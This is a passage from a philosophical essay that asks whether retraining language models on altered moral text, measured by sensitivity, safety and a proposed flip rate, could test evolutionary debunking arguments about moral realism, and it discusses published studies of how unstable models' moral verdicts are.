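# Can Retraining Language Models on Altered Moral Text Test Moral Debunking Arguments?

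## What do debunking arguments claim, and what do sensitivity and safety mean?

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief loses its justification because of how people came to hold it. In the best-known examples in moral philosophy, debunkers argue that natural selection shaped the human tendency to make moral judgments, and would have shaped it the same way whatever the moral truth had been, so the resulting judgments deserve no trust. Philosophers have argued about this for about two decades, mostly without experiments, because nobody can rerun human evolution.

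Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also give moral judgments, which come from the text developers train them on. A researcher with enough computing power can alter the moral content of that text, retrain the same program from scratch, and see which judgments change. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with debunking arguments in mind, though researchers have run related ones for other purposes. How much an experiment designed for this purpose could settle depends on what debunkers claim and on sensitivity and safety, two conditions philosophers use to try to explain what it takes for a belief to track the truth.

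### The form of the argument

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives such arguments a common form:

- *Causal premise.* Some process X explains why a person believes that p.
- *Epistemic premise.* X does not track the truth about p.
- *Conclusion.* The person's belief that p is unjustified.

Every belief has causes, so the causal premise alone doesn't undermine a belief. The cause must also fail to track the truth, as a coin toss does. If someone tossed a coin to settle whether to believe that p, and later finds this out, they cannot reasonably go on believing it. Kahane also requires that the process the debunker cites leave no room for another process that would have tracked the truth. With more musical talent, Einstein might never have taken up physics, and so might never have come to believe the theory of relativity, but this gives nobody a reason to doubt the theory.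 Another example is the conjecture that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that supposedly causes self-loathing. If the disease only drew Marx's attention to something for which he then found good reasons, those reasons still support his belief.

Even a successful debunking argument against the belief that p leaves open whether p is true. Epistemologists distinguish rebutting evidence, which supports the denial of a belief, from undermining evidence, which removes the belief's support. Suppose you believe that a shop is open because a friend told you so. Seeing the shutters down rebuts the belief. Finding out that your friend was talking about a different shop undermines it, because you lose your reason to think the shop is open without gaining a reason to think it is closed. Debunkers offer undermining evidence. Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019) point out in *Modal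 Security* that learning where moral beliefs come from doesn't give anyone a reason to think that slavery is not wrong. Kahane adds that both sides of a moral dispute can be vulnerable to debunking at once, so debunking the belief that p does not establish not-p.

The phrase "does not track the truth" is the imprecise part of the debunking argument. Sinclair, in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, finds considerable agreement on a minimal reading, on which a process fails to track the truth if one can explain the resulting belief without assuming that the belief is true. This reading is too weak for the debunker. People's belief that the sun will rise tomorrow is justified, even though tomorrow's sunrise doesn't help explain why they believe it. The debunker needs a stronger claim, for instance that moral beliefs are insensitive, unsafe, or unreliable. Sinclair argues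 that none of these follows from the minimal reading, and much of the dispute is about this gap.

Debunkers usually target moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, divides realism into four theses: moral language has a literal meaning, moral claims express beliefs, at least some of them are true, and their truth does not depend on minds or language. The last thesis makes realism vulnerable to debunking. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate why by contrasting morality with etiquette. Tracing beliefs about table manners to people's attitudes does not debunk them, because those attitudes determine what good manners are. Kahane holds that evolutionary debunking arguments work only if morality is unlike etiquette in this respect.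 Sinclair is less sure, since some philosophers who reject realism still consider moral judgments justified, and debunking could threaten that justification.

### Street and Joyce

Sharon Street and Richard Joyce gave the two versions of the debunking argument that most later writers discuss. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, starts from the premise that human evaluative judgments are "thoroughly saturated with evolutionary influence". People nearly everywhere judge that their children's survival matters, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favors. Opposite judgments are possible, such as that altruists deserve punishment, but creatures who lived by them would have left few descendants, and they are not the judgments we find.

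Street thinks selection shaped such judgments indirectly. It acted on more basic tendencies, like the unreflective pull a chimpanzee may feel to help another that groomed it, and these in turn shaped what people judge on reflection. With different tendencies, people would have made different judgments. If humans had evolved more like lions, males would often have felt that killing another male's offspring was called for, and females would not have held it against them. If humans had evolved more like social insects, they might have valued their own survival only for its use to the community.

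The realist now has to say how these evolutionary pressures relate to the independent truths about value. Street writes that if there is no relation, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting wind and tide steer the boat, which could get there only by luck. Reflection doesn't help, because people can assess some of their evaluative judgments only by relying on others that have the same origin.

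Suppose instead that there is a relation, because ancestors who grasped truths about value did better for it. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis with a stronger rival, the adaptive link account. The rival holds that evaluative judgments helped our ancestors, whether or not they were true, by connecting circumstances with useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot surface. Street finds the adaptive link account simpler, clearer and more informative, and concludes that realists have no good answer. She argues that we should give up realism and keep most of our values.

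Joyce reaches a more sceptical conclusion. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), whose central passages Sinclair quotes, Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. A person who has always believed this finds out that someone once slipped them the pill. The belief may still be true, but it now belongs on what Joyce calls "the dubious list". Joyce argues that discovering the evolutionary origin of morality has the same effect, because it shows that moral beliefs come from "a process that is entirely independent of their truth".

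One reply is that evolution gave humans only the ability to think in moral terms and left the particular judgments to upbringing and argument. Joyce responds by imagining a second pill that makes a person form beliefs about Napoleon, while incidental features of the surroundings randomly determine what those beliefs are. These beliefs seem no better justified than those the first pill produces.

The two pills reflect a difference between the versions: Joyce's hypothesis concerns the possession of moral concepts, while Street's concerns the tendency to apply them in particular ways. Sinclair observes that neither hypothesis explains every moral judgment, and that a hypothesis about only the capacity for moral judgment does not by itself explain any. To fill this gap, debunkers assume that the other influences on a judgment, such as culture, are equally unconnected with moral truth.

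The causal premise is shaky in the human case, and this is where a rerun would be most useful. Street presents the evolutionary story as speculation, though she thinks its outlines are secure, and puts the whole argument in conditional form. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on both Street's and Joyce's hypotheses on empirical and theoretical grounds, and finds it unlikely that a better one is close at hand. Kahane thinks that the variety of values between and within cultures makes a straightforward evolutionary explanation of all of them very implausible. In *Irrealism and the Genealogy of Morals*, Joyce (2013) regards a modest argument that only tries to shift the burden of proof as the most promising.

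### Sensitivity and safety

Nozick (1981), in *Philosophical Explanations*, observed that intermediate steps connect a fact with somebody's belief in it, and that those steps can sometimes occur, and produce the belief, without the fact. Nozick's condition for knowledge rules such cases out. A belief that p, formed by method M, is *sensitive* if the person would not have believed p by M had p been false. In symbols:

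¬p □→ ¬B(p)

Here B(p) stands for "the person believes p by method M", and the boxed arrow reads "if it were so that..., it would be so that...". To apply the condition, we consider a situation where p is false but which is otherwise as similar as possible to the actual one, and ask whether the person still believes p there. Philosophers call this situation the nearest possible world. For example, someone looks out and sees a tree in the garden. If nobody had planted one, they would have seen a lawn and believed there was no tree, so their actual belief that there is a tree is sensitive.

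The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* describes problems with the sensitivity condition. One involves the belief that one is not a brain in a vat, fed illusions by a machine. A brain in a vat would also believe this, so the belief is insensitive, and under this condition nobody knows it to be true. But people do know that they have hands, and having hands implies not being a handless brain. Nozick therefore had to accept that a person can know one thing, see that a second follows from it, and still not know the second.

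Ernest Sosa proposed in 1999 to turn the conditional round:

B(p) □→ p

A *safety* condition requires that if the person were to believe p, p would be true. In other words, a safe belief could not easily have been false. In Bertrand Russell's stopped-clock example, a woman glances at a clock that reads twelve. It is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief about the time is true but unsafe, because she would have been wrong if she had looked a few minutes earlier or later.

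The two formulas are not equivalent, though they look it, because with conditionals of this sort "if A, then B" does not imply "if not B, then not A." The encyclopedia borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis. It may be true that if Boris had gone to the party, Olga would still have gone. It does not follow that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have too, since he might have gone precisely because she was not there.

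A belief can therefore be safe without being sensitive. Suppose someone leaves a tray of ice on a hot balcony, goes to work, and at noon believes that the ice has melted. The ice could hardly have failed to melt, so the belief is safe. But if it had somehow not melted, the person, still at work, would have believed that it had, so the belief is not sensitive.

A smoke alarm with a loose battery illustrates the reverse case. It never sounds without smoke, but it stays silent half the time when there is smoke. A man upstairs who relies on the alarm hears it and believes that there is smoke in the kitchen. His belief is sensitive, because he would not have held it if there had been no smoke. But he could easily have ended up with a false belief on the question, since the battery might well have failed and he would then have believed there was no smoke.

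This man's belief is safe by Sosa's formula, because the formula covers only cases in which he believes that there is smoke. Clarke-Doane and Baras use a wider definition, which counts a belief as unsafe if the same method could easily have led to a false belief on *whether* p. A belief can then be unsafe in two ways: p could easily have been false while the person still believed it, or the person could easily have believed the opposite while p stayed true. The second way matters a great deal in ethics because many realists hold that the most basic moral truths could not have been different, which leaves only the question of how easily we could have believed something else.

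Clarke-Doane and Baras tie each condition to a kind of undermining evidence. If you learn that you took a pill that unpredictably produces either the belief that p or the belief that not-p, you have reason to think you could easily have believed the opposite, and so to doubt that your belief is safe. If you learn instead that you were bound to believe p, as a vain driver is bound to think well of their own driving, you may worry that you would have believed p even if it were false, which is a doubt about sensitivity.

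Both worries appear in the debunking literature, often together. Street's examples of lions and social insects suggest that humans might have valued quite different things. The claim that evolution would have produced the same beliefs whatever the moral facts were suggests that our values were fixed in advance. But the two worries don't always apply to the same belief. If selection was certain to make any creature like us care for its young, a debunker can still object that this belief is insensitive to the moral facts, but it is hard to argue that we could easily have believed the opposite. Debunkers should say which worry applies to which belief, since the two need different evidence.

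### Why both conditions depend on a method

Both definitions mention a method, and an example that goes back to Nozick shows why they must. A grandmother sees that her grandson looks healthy and believes that he is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her that he was fine, and she would still have believed it. Without the reference to a method, her belief would count as insensitive, which seems wrong, because she can see him. Holding the method fixed avoids this result, because if he had been ill and she had *looked at him*, she would have noticed. The same applies to safety. She could easily have relied on the family's word and been wrong, but that does not make the belief she formed by looking unsafe.

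Judging whether a belief is safe requires deciding how finely to describe the method used to form it. The grandmother's method could be "by sight", or "by sight, close up, in good light, of a person she knows well". A broad description includes more cases in which the method leads to error, so it makes beliefs look less safe. Epistemologists call the difficulty of choosing a description the generality problem, and Clarke-Doane and Baras say they know of no settled answer to it.

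It is similarly unclear which questions count. They describe someone who works out tips by bad rules that happen to give the right result for 20% of $9.98 ($2.00 after rounding). The rules would always give the correct answer to that sum, but the belief is still unsafe because they could easily have given a wrong answer to a similar one. Safety therefore covers questions "similar enough" to the original, and nobody has a formula for that either. Checking whether a moral belief about lying to a patient is safe may also require looking at verdicts on lying to a colleague.

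### How a language model comes by its moral judgments

A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every word or word-part that might come next. Developers train it on a *corpus*, a body of text that may run to trillions of words. In each step the training program takes some passages, compares the model's predictions with the words that really follow, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made those words more probable. The quantity it drives down is the prediction error, or loss:

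L = −Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, ..., wₜ₋₁)

This formula adds up how improbable the model made each actual word wₜ, given the words before it, over all positions t in the text. If the corpus often continues "torturing the prisoner was" with "cruel" and seldom with "kind", training makes the model assign a higher probability to "cruel". The formula contains no term for whether cruelty is wrong or whether water boils at 100 degrees. Models still give the correct boiling point because the people who wrote the corpus mostly had it right.

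This first, large stage is *pretraining*. Developers then adjust the model by *fine-tuning*, a much smaller round of training on chosen material, such as sample answers or examples that human raters preferred. A finished chatbot's moral judgments reflect both stages. Pretraining a leading model is very expensive, so a researcher who wants many altered copies will usually work with small models or vary only the fine-tuning. A *counterfactual corpus* is a corpus that a researcher has altered to see what a model would have learned from it.

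Training also depends on chance, because the weights start at random values and the program shuffles the passages. These random choices come from a generator that starts from a single number, the *seed*. Models trained on the same corpus with different seeds mostly behave alike but may differ on particular questions. Since the seed has nothing to do with morality, a moral verdict that changes with it is an accident.

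A *verdict* here is a model's answer to a moral question, for instance that it is wrong to break a promise to a dying friend. To have learned a moral *concept*, the model must also use "wrong" systematically, applying the word to cases that are not in the corpus, connecting it with blame and with reasons not to act, and distinguishing it from "illegal" and "unpopular". Some mechanism inside the network should also support this use across many questions, so that the answers are not just remembered sentences. These criteria concern how the model functions and leave open whether it understands anything. Two models can share a concept and disagree in their verdicts, just as two people can disagree about eating meat while meaning the same thing by "wrong". The distinction matches the one between Joyce, who is concerned with why humans have moral concepts at all, and Street, who is concerned with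 the judgments they make using those concepts.

### From evolution to training

We can restate the debunking argument for a model. The causal premise is that training on this corpus, with this objective, explains the model's verdict that p. The epistemic premise is that such training does not track moral truth. Since it is doubtful that models have beliefs in the full sense, the conclusion should be that the verdict gives nobody a reason to believe p.

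| In the argument about humans | In the argument about a model |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training |
| Reproductive success | Low prediction error, then good ratings in fine-tuning |
| Ancestral conditions | The corpus and the objective |
| Genetic drift and other accidents | The random seed |
| The capacity for moral thought (Joyce) | The learned moral concept |
| Tendencies to judge one way or another (Street) | Verdicts |

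The match is imperfect, mainly because a corpus is full of moral writing and the ancestral environment had none. In this respect a model is more like a person raised in a culture than a species under selection. This brings it closer to the debunking arguments that Kahane calls historical. The ethicist Peter Singer, for example, has suggested that people think as they do about abortion, suicide and euthanasia because Christianity dominated their society for two thousand years. A researcher could remove Christian writing, and the writing most obviously derived from it, from a corpus, train a new model, and ask it about euthanasia. This would imitate the process Singer describes much more directly than the one Street describes, though it would not show what caused anyone's actual opinion.

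Dale and Saad ask what happens to the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to act on an appropriate set of values, if debunkers are right about the values of the people building the systems. An engineer who has good evidence that evolution debunks her values should not, it seems, simply build them in. She might instead tell the system to follow whatever moral theory is true, but a sufficiently sweeping debunking argument casts doubt on that choice too, because it also rests on a judgment about value. Dale and Saad consider such sweeping arguments the least plausible and are more interested in narrower ones, such as those against retributive or egoistic values, which may leave room for correction. They do not propose retraining as a test of debunking arguments, but a moral verdict that retraining showed to depend on some odd feature of the corpus would be a natural candidate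 for the kind of local correction they have in mind.

Retraining could most clearly test the causal premise of a debunking argument. If someone says that a certain body of text explains a verdict, an experimenter can remove the text, retrain the model and ask again. If the verdict survives, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete. An experimenter can also measure how easily the verdict might have been different by varying the seed or the choice of texts. With humans, we can mostly only guess at the answers. A contributor to AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer questions from the public, complains that Nozick's condition is useless in practice because nobody can visit the nearest possible world in which a belief is false to see what people believe there. A retrained model is an actual case of what the same kind of process produces from a different start, though it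 doesn't let us visit another possible world.

Whether such a case counts depends on how broadly we describe the method. This is the generality problem, and we can't choose the right description by experiment. If the method is "putting the question to this finished model", a retrained model uses a different method, so its answers are as irrelevant as the family's testimony was in the grandmother case. If the method is "training a model of this design on this corpus", only runs with other seeds are relevant. Models trained on other corpora are relevant only if the method is something as broad as "training a model on human writing".

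The epistemic premise is harder to test because people wrote the corpus. If some of them grasped moral truths, those truths help explain why the text reads as it does, and so indirectly why the model answers as it does. This is so even though one can explain how training lowers the prediction error without mentioning moral truth, which may seem enough to establish the premise on its minimal reading. Whether training tracks moral truth then depends on whether the writers did, which is the same question debunking arguments raise about humans. Retraining also will not settle whether moral realism is true, or whether an insensitive or unsafe belief is for that reason unjustified. Nor will it settle the converse principle that Clarke-Doane and Baras examine, Modal Security, on which evidence can undermine a belief *only* by giving reason to doubt that it is sensitive or safe. These questions have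 to be argued for separately.

Even the simplest result bears on safety only if we assume a moral premise. Suppose a model retrained on altered text calls slavery permissible. The experimenter can observe that the verdict changed, but to conclude that the new verdict is mistaken, they have to rely on the belief that slavery is wrong, which is one of the beliefs the debunker has asked us to stop trusting.

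## Can sensitivity be tested if basic moral truths could not have been different?

Debunkers often say that moral beliefs fail the sensitivity condition. The philosopher Michael Ruse, for example, imagines two worlds identical except that only one contains an objective morality, and says that people in both would think and act exactly alike. Baker-Hytch's first premise, in *Debunking Arguments in Parallel*, is that humans would have evolved the same dispositions to form moral beliefs even if the moral facts had been completely different. The second is that a belief lacks warrant (whatever turns a true belief into knowledge) if the person would still have held it had it been false.

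To test the first premise on a model, a retraining experiment would have to change the moral facts, train the model again, and check whether its verdicts change. Nobody can change the moral facts, and most realists think the most basic ones could not have been different. If they couldn't have been, it isn't even clear what the first premise means.

### Basic moral truths and trivial conditionals

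Clarke-Doane and Baras divide moral truths into two kinds. Basic ones link a non-moral description F to a moral property M:

For all x, if F(x), then M(x)

A basic moral truth might be that it is wrong to cause people pain that benefits nobody. Derivative truths follow from a basic truth together with non-moral facts. The truth that Hitler was wicked is derivative because it depends on what he did, and he could have done something else.

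The usual reason for thinking that basic moral truths are necessary is *supervenience*, the principle that two things cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. If F describes everything non-moral about a wrong act, then any act that fits F, in any possible world, is also wrong. This only shows that principles with extremely long descriptions like F are necessary, but realists commonly think that short principles, like the one about pain, are necessary too.

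On the standard account of conditionals, which goes back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the nearest possible worlds where A holds. If A holds in no possible world, the conditional counts as trivially true. Now let p be a basic moral truth. No possible world makes p false, so the sensitivity condition

¬p □→ ¬B(p)

is true, and anyone who believes p has a sensitive belief. But the debunker's conditional, ¬p □→ B(p), is true for the same reason. Neither tells us anything about where the belief came from. Someone who tossed a coin to decide whether to believe a hard theorem of arithmetic would also end up with a sensitive belief, provided the theorem was true and the coin came up the right way. (The wider version of safety still catches this case, because the coin could easily have landed the other way.)

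Clarke-Doane (2015), in *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, concludes that debunkers cannot fault basic moral beliefs for being insensitive. On this view, Joyce's example of a pill that causes a belief about Napoleon is a poor analogy. Napoleon could have won at Waterloo, so it makes sense to ask what someone who had taken the pill would have believed if Napoleon had won. If basic moral truths are necessary, it makes no sense to ask what we would have believed if they had been different.

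This argument assumes that our basic moral beliefs are true, and necessarily so, which may seem to beg the question. On the first assumption, Clarke-Doane replies that any explanation of why eyesight is reliable also assumes that there are objects to see. As for the second, the belief that basic moral truths are necessary is initially about as justified as the belief that they are true, so a debunker can't set it aside without undermining it.

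Derivative moral beliefs need separate treatment because they could have been false. Clarke-Doane gives the example of the American invasion of Iraq. If the invasion had not been wrong, it would have differed in some non-moral respect, and our beliefs about it would have changed accordingly. This holds even if the basic moral truths are contingent, because a world where the invasion went differently is presumably closer to ours than one with different moral principles. But whether our beliefs would have changed is an empirical question, and for many people the answer may be no. Someone who opposes every war their government starts, for example, would have condemned the invasion whatever it was like.

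### Supposing the impossible

Debunkers have tried two ways to make the conditional about basic truths less trivial. One is to read "if p were false" as describing a *conceptual possibility*, meaning anything we can intelligibly imagine. After her paper on the Darwinian dilemma, Street wrote that as a purely conceptual matter "normative truths might be anything". People who disagree about basic principles seem to understand each other, so we can suppose that the other side is right and ask what evolution would then have led us to believe.

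Clarke-Doane answers with an example about rocks. Some metaphysicians hold that particles arranged in the shape of a rock do not compose any further object, so strictly speaking there are no rocks. We can make sense of this view, and if it were true we would still believe in rocks, because the particles would look and feel the same. If this kind of insensitivity undermined moral beliefs, it would also undermine beliefs about fires, predators and cliffs, which Street explicitly says her argument does not undermine.

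Leng's *Debunking, Supervenience, and Hume's Principle* raises a different difficulty. If supervenience is part of our concept of morality, then imagining that the moral facts are different from *how they are* means imagining some non-moral difference as well, and we can't assume that evolution would have gone the same way. Imagining that the moral facts are different from *how we take them to be* is easier. We do it whenever we admit that an opponent may be right, and nothing non-moral has to change. Leng thinks sensitivity requires the first kind of supposition. She grants that the non-moral difference might be irrelevant to evolution, such as the spin of a distant particle. But if moral standing depends on things like the capacity to suffer, a world where our children's lives did not matter would be very different from ours.

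Matthew Bedke, whom Leng discusses, thinks debunkers should use the second kind. He proposes that we keep the actual world as it is, suppose that our moral beliefs about it are mistaken, and check whether the explanation of those beliefs still works. Leng replies that this turns an argument about how beliefs vary with the facts into a complaint that realists rely on an unexplained coincidence, which may be a good complaint but isn't about sensitivity.

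The other way is to allow impossible worlds. Baker-Hytch takes the case for this from Daniel Nolan, who pointed out that philosophers constantly reason about theories that are necessarily false if they are false at all. For example, materialists argue that if mind and body were separate substances, there would be an intolerable problem about how they interact. But if every conditional with an impossible antecedent is trivially true, it is also true that there would be no such problem, and the argument is worthless. Since arguments like this don't seem worthless, Nolan allows that some of these conditionals, known as *counterpossibles*, are true and others false, depending on what happens in the nearest impossible worlds.

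Baker-Hytch then applies this to non-naturalist realism, the view that moral facts are distinct from natural facts and cause nothing. If such facts were different or absent, the causal history of the world would be the same, and natural selection would have favored the same dispositions. The debunker's first premise is therefore true on this view.

A realist will be reluctant to call this a victory for the debunker, because so many other beliefs fail the same test. Clarke-Doane's *Debunking Arguments* gives the example of a chair. If, impossibly, atoms arranged like a chair had failed to compose one, we would still have believed that they did. The philosopher Hartry Field makes the same observation about mathematics. A debunker who doesn't want to give up nearly all beliefs in necessary truths has to explain why the moral case is worse, and insensitivity alone won't explain it.

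### Why an edited corpus cannot supply the missing case

On this reading, the first premise rests on the assumption that moral facts cause nothing. Biology adds little to it, and experiments with language models would also add little.

Suppose a researcher rewrites a corpus so that every passage about cruelty treats it as admirable, and the retrained model calls cruelty admirable. This shows that the model's verdict depends on its training text. But according to the realist, cruelty is still as wrong as it was before the rewrite. To test whether the verdict is sensitive to the moral truth, we would need a case where cruelty was not wrong, and rewriting the corpus does not provide one.

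An experimenter might instead try to build the corpus that people *would have written* if cruelty had not been wrong. Its contents would depend on whether moral facts influence what people write. If they have no influence, as the debunker thinks, the corpus would be the same word for word. Training on it with the same seed would give the same model, so we know the result without running the experiment. If moral facts do have an influence, because some writers grasped them, the corpus would be different, but nobody can say in what way without first knowing how those writers came to grasp them. The experiment is then impossible to set up, and more computing power wouldn't help.

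### An invented plant

Derivative moral truths don't have this problem, because they vary with non-moral facts that a corpus can describe. The following experiment would need only ordinary methods, but nobody seems to have run it.

A researcher invents a plant, tolwort, and generates two sets of documents about it, such as botanical entries, recipes and travel diaries. In the first set, everyone who eats tolwort has severe stomach pain for several hours and then recovers. In the second, eating it has no ill effects. The documents otherwise match sentence by sentence. Neither set states or implies a moral verdict, which rules out documents like a letter apologizing for serving tolwort at dinner. The researcher trains copies of the same model on one set or the other, then asks each copy whether it is wrong for a host to serve tolwort to a guest who has never heard of it.

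Let p be the claim that serving tolwort is wrong, and hold fixed the principle about pain that benefits nobody. In the nearest world where p is false, tolwort is harmless, and we know what truthful writers there would say about it. The second set of documents can therefore represent their testimony, which no corpus could do for a basic moral truth if such truths could not have been false. Since tolwort doesn't exist, both sets only stand in for honest reports about a possible world. Whether a model's reliance on such testimony is a weakness is a separate question.

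Before interpreting the answers, the researcher should ask each model whether eating tolwort hurts, because a model that has not learned this can't be expected to use it. A third set of documents, in which only the color of the flowers changes, would show how much verdicts move when nothing relevant has changed, and so would training each version with several seeds. The question should also rule out other objections to the host's behavior, such as the risk of an allergy.

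| Verdict after "painful" documents | Verdict after "harmless" documents | What it suggests, if both models learned the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Not wrong | The verdict follows the fact that makes the act wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | The verdict is insensitive, perhaps because the model condemns serving any unfamiliar plant |
| Not wrong | Not wrong | The model has learned that tolwort hurts but does not apply this to the host |
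| Not wrong | Wrong | Some accident of the documents, or an unexpected principle, determines the verdict |

The result in the first row seems the most likely, because ordinary text so often connects hurting people with wrongdoing. A *naturalist* realist, who holds that moral properties are natural properties, could draw support from it. If being wrong just is, say, causing pain that benefits nobody, then a model whose verdicts track such pain is tracking wrongness itself. In real cases, pain also affects what people write, so wrongness would help explain the verdict. Baker-Hytch thinks debunking arguments more clearly challenge non-naturalists, and notes that some debunkers agree.

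A debunker can accept the result and still deny that it supports the principle. Suppose a model's earlier training taught it that a good host makes guests suffer. It would approve of serving tolwort after reading the first set of documents and see no merit in it after reading the second. Its verdicts would follow the same fact just as closely, but in the opposite direction. The experiment measures whether a model applies its principle to the facts, and both models do. Clarke-Doane's argument about Iraq has the same limit because it assumes that our basic moral beliefs are true. The naturalist's identification of wrongness with a kind of pain is also a basic claim, and no description of a plant is evidence for or against it.

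### Changing the question instead of the corpus

Researchers can also leave the model as it is and change the question. The model's verdict should change when they alter a morally relevant fact and stay the same when they alter an irrelevant one. Both tests are necessary, since a model that answered "wrong" to every question would pass the second.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) contains material for the first test. It uses 73 pairs of unfinished sentences that differ in a morally relevant way, such as "Lying to save innocent lives is morally" and "Lying to save your public face is morally", along with 32 non-moral control pairs. The paper uses these pairs to find the parts of a network involved in moral answers, but similar pairs could show whether a model's verdicts depend on the reason for a lie.

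Most of the published figures concern the second test. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 "moral distractors", half short stories and half images, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. A pleasant story might describe a picnic and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They added the distractors to three sets of moral questions and tested four families of models. One set had 687 scenarios with a clearly better option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them, and 680 harder dilemmas.

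Unpleasant stories generally made the models less likely to choose the action that followed the moral rule. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, the probability fell by more than 30 percentage points on average in the *clear* scenarios. Much of this drop seems to come from putting any story in front of the question, rather than from the story's emotional tone. Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered this model's score, and the largest average gap between unpleasant and neutral stories for any model in these scenarios was a little over 10 points.

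The effects varied widely between models and tasks. When the models judged other people's behavior in short everyday situations, unpleasant stories raised the probability that Qwen3-4B, another small model, would answer "It's wrong" by over 20 points on average, and by over 15 points compared with neutral stories. The stories had no statistically significant effect on GPT-4.1's judgments of other people. Unpleasant images moved the average probability by less than two points. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect and sometimes increased it, while letting them reason before answering reduced it but did not remove it. Shaw and colleagues also admit that people can dispute what counts as morally irrelevant. A bad smell may be irrelevant to whether you should help a stranger, but a story about a bad day could be a partial excuse. They removed the most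 extreme stories for this reason.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) changes the dilemmas themselves. It uses 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A separate model rewrote the posts, and two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten versions and agreed that all 100 kept the core conflict. Four models then gave about 129,000 verdicts on who was at fault. In this study, a "flip" means that one model changes its verdict when the prompt changes, which is different from the flip rate across retrained models.

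| What changed | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Nothing (disagreement across three identical runs) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| A short cue meant to persuade, such as "most people say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| The narrator's point of view | 24.3% |
| The order of verdict and explanation | 22.8% |
| No set format for the answer | 55.0% |

On average, then, trivial edits changed verdicts no more often than asking again did, but individual models differed. GPT-4.1 disagreed with itself across identical runs on only 3.9% of posts but flipped on 7.3% after trivial edits, so its verdicts did respond to details that should not matter. DeepSeek V3 disagreed with itself on 13.4% of posts and flipped on only 8.2% after trivial edits.

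The larger numbers are harder to interpret. Changing the point of view also meant removing the forum's own vocabulary and adjusting the instructions to the model, and these changes may account for some of the 24.3%. The persuasive cues can be real evidence, since it is relevant if someone admits to having behaved this way before. But one cue is hard to defend as evidence. A man asked whether he was wrong to question his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. When his closing question was replaced by "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

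The flips were also concentrated in unclear cases. Verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped 54.0% of the time, while verdicts that the other person was at fault flipped 8.9% of the time. If many flips happen in cases where reasonable people would also hesitate, the overall rates understate how responsive the models are to relevant features in clear cases. However, Llama's result shows that small models can be unstable in clear cases too.

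Some evidence also suggests that models identify the right features even amid irrelevant material. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) had eight models list the morally relevant features of a situation under five kinds of noise, including emotional distractions and unrelated earlier conversation. The noise often changed the number of features listed, but their content stayed similar for every model under every condition. This doesn't contradict the other two studies, because a model could list the same considerations each time and still weigh them differently.

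A researcher could also run the tolwort test without retraining, by stating in the question that the plant hurts or that it doesn't. This would check whether a trained model applies a principle to a fact it is given in the question. Only the version with retraining would check whether facts learned during training affect the model's verdict. In either version, the researcher should ask the question in many wordings, from more than one point of view and with more than one answer format, because a difference between the "painful" and "harmless" models means little if rewording the question changes the answers just as much.

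## How could retraining measure whether a moral belief is safe?

A 2021 proposal describes how AI could be used for an experiment in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether any are true. A "Scientist AI" would study the world as a human researcher does, perhaps without emotions or human biases. After a while, its makers would examine what it had learned. If they found a statement like "pain is bad", that would support the view that we can learn moral facts by observation, as we learn scientific facts. It would count against this view if they found no moral statements, or only a summary of what people prefer. If the result was unclear, they could change the design and run the experiment again.

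A language model would make a poor Scientist AI because its training text is full of people writing that pain is bad, so finding that claim in the model shows very little. But retraining can help measure safety, which concerns how easily a method could have produced a false belief. One way to estimate this is to repeat the training many times and count how often it produces a false belief.

### The flip rate

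The experimenter first fixes the method, which consists of the model's design, the training objective, and the training procedure, including any fine-tuning. The experiment then has four steps.

1. Choose a rule for altering the original corpus, such as "replace a random tenth of the documents".
2. Use the rule to produce n corpora, and train one model on each with its own seed.
3. Ask every model the same moral questions.
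4. For each question q, count the models whose verdict differs from the original model's. Call this number k.

The flip rate is then

f(q) = k / n

Step 3 requires asking each question several times, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. Two identical models that each answer "wrong" nine times out of ten will disagree 18% of the time if each is asked only once. Taking the majority of 15 answers from each model almost eliminates these false flips. The wording and answer format also need to vary, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts matched only 67.6% of the time between two structured ways of putting the same dilemma. The experimenter should also record the percentages, because a model that goes from answering "wrong" 95% of the time to 55% has changed considerably, even though its majority verdict is the same.

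Refusals need to be counted separately from false verdicts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who sees a car coming and believes that one is. She might easily have been looking at a squirrel instead and formed no belief about the car, but this does not make her belief unsafe. Similarly, a retrained model that declines to answer has not given a false verdict.

The nearest published relative of the flip rate comes from research on fairness. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained many models on random resamples of the same data and measured "self-consistency", the probability that two of the models agree about a given case. With k dissenters among n models, it is

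SC = 1 − 2k(n − k) / (n(n − 1))

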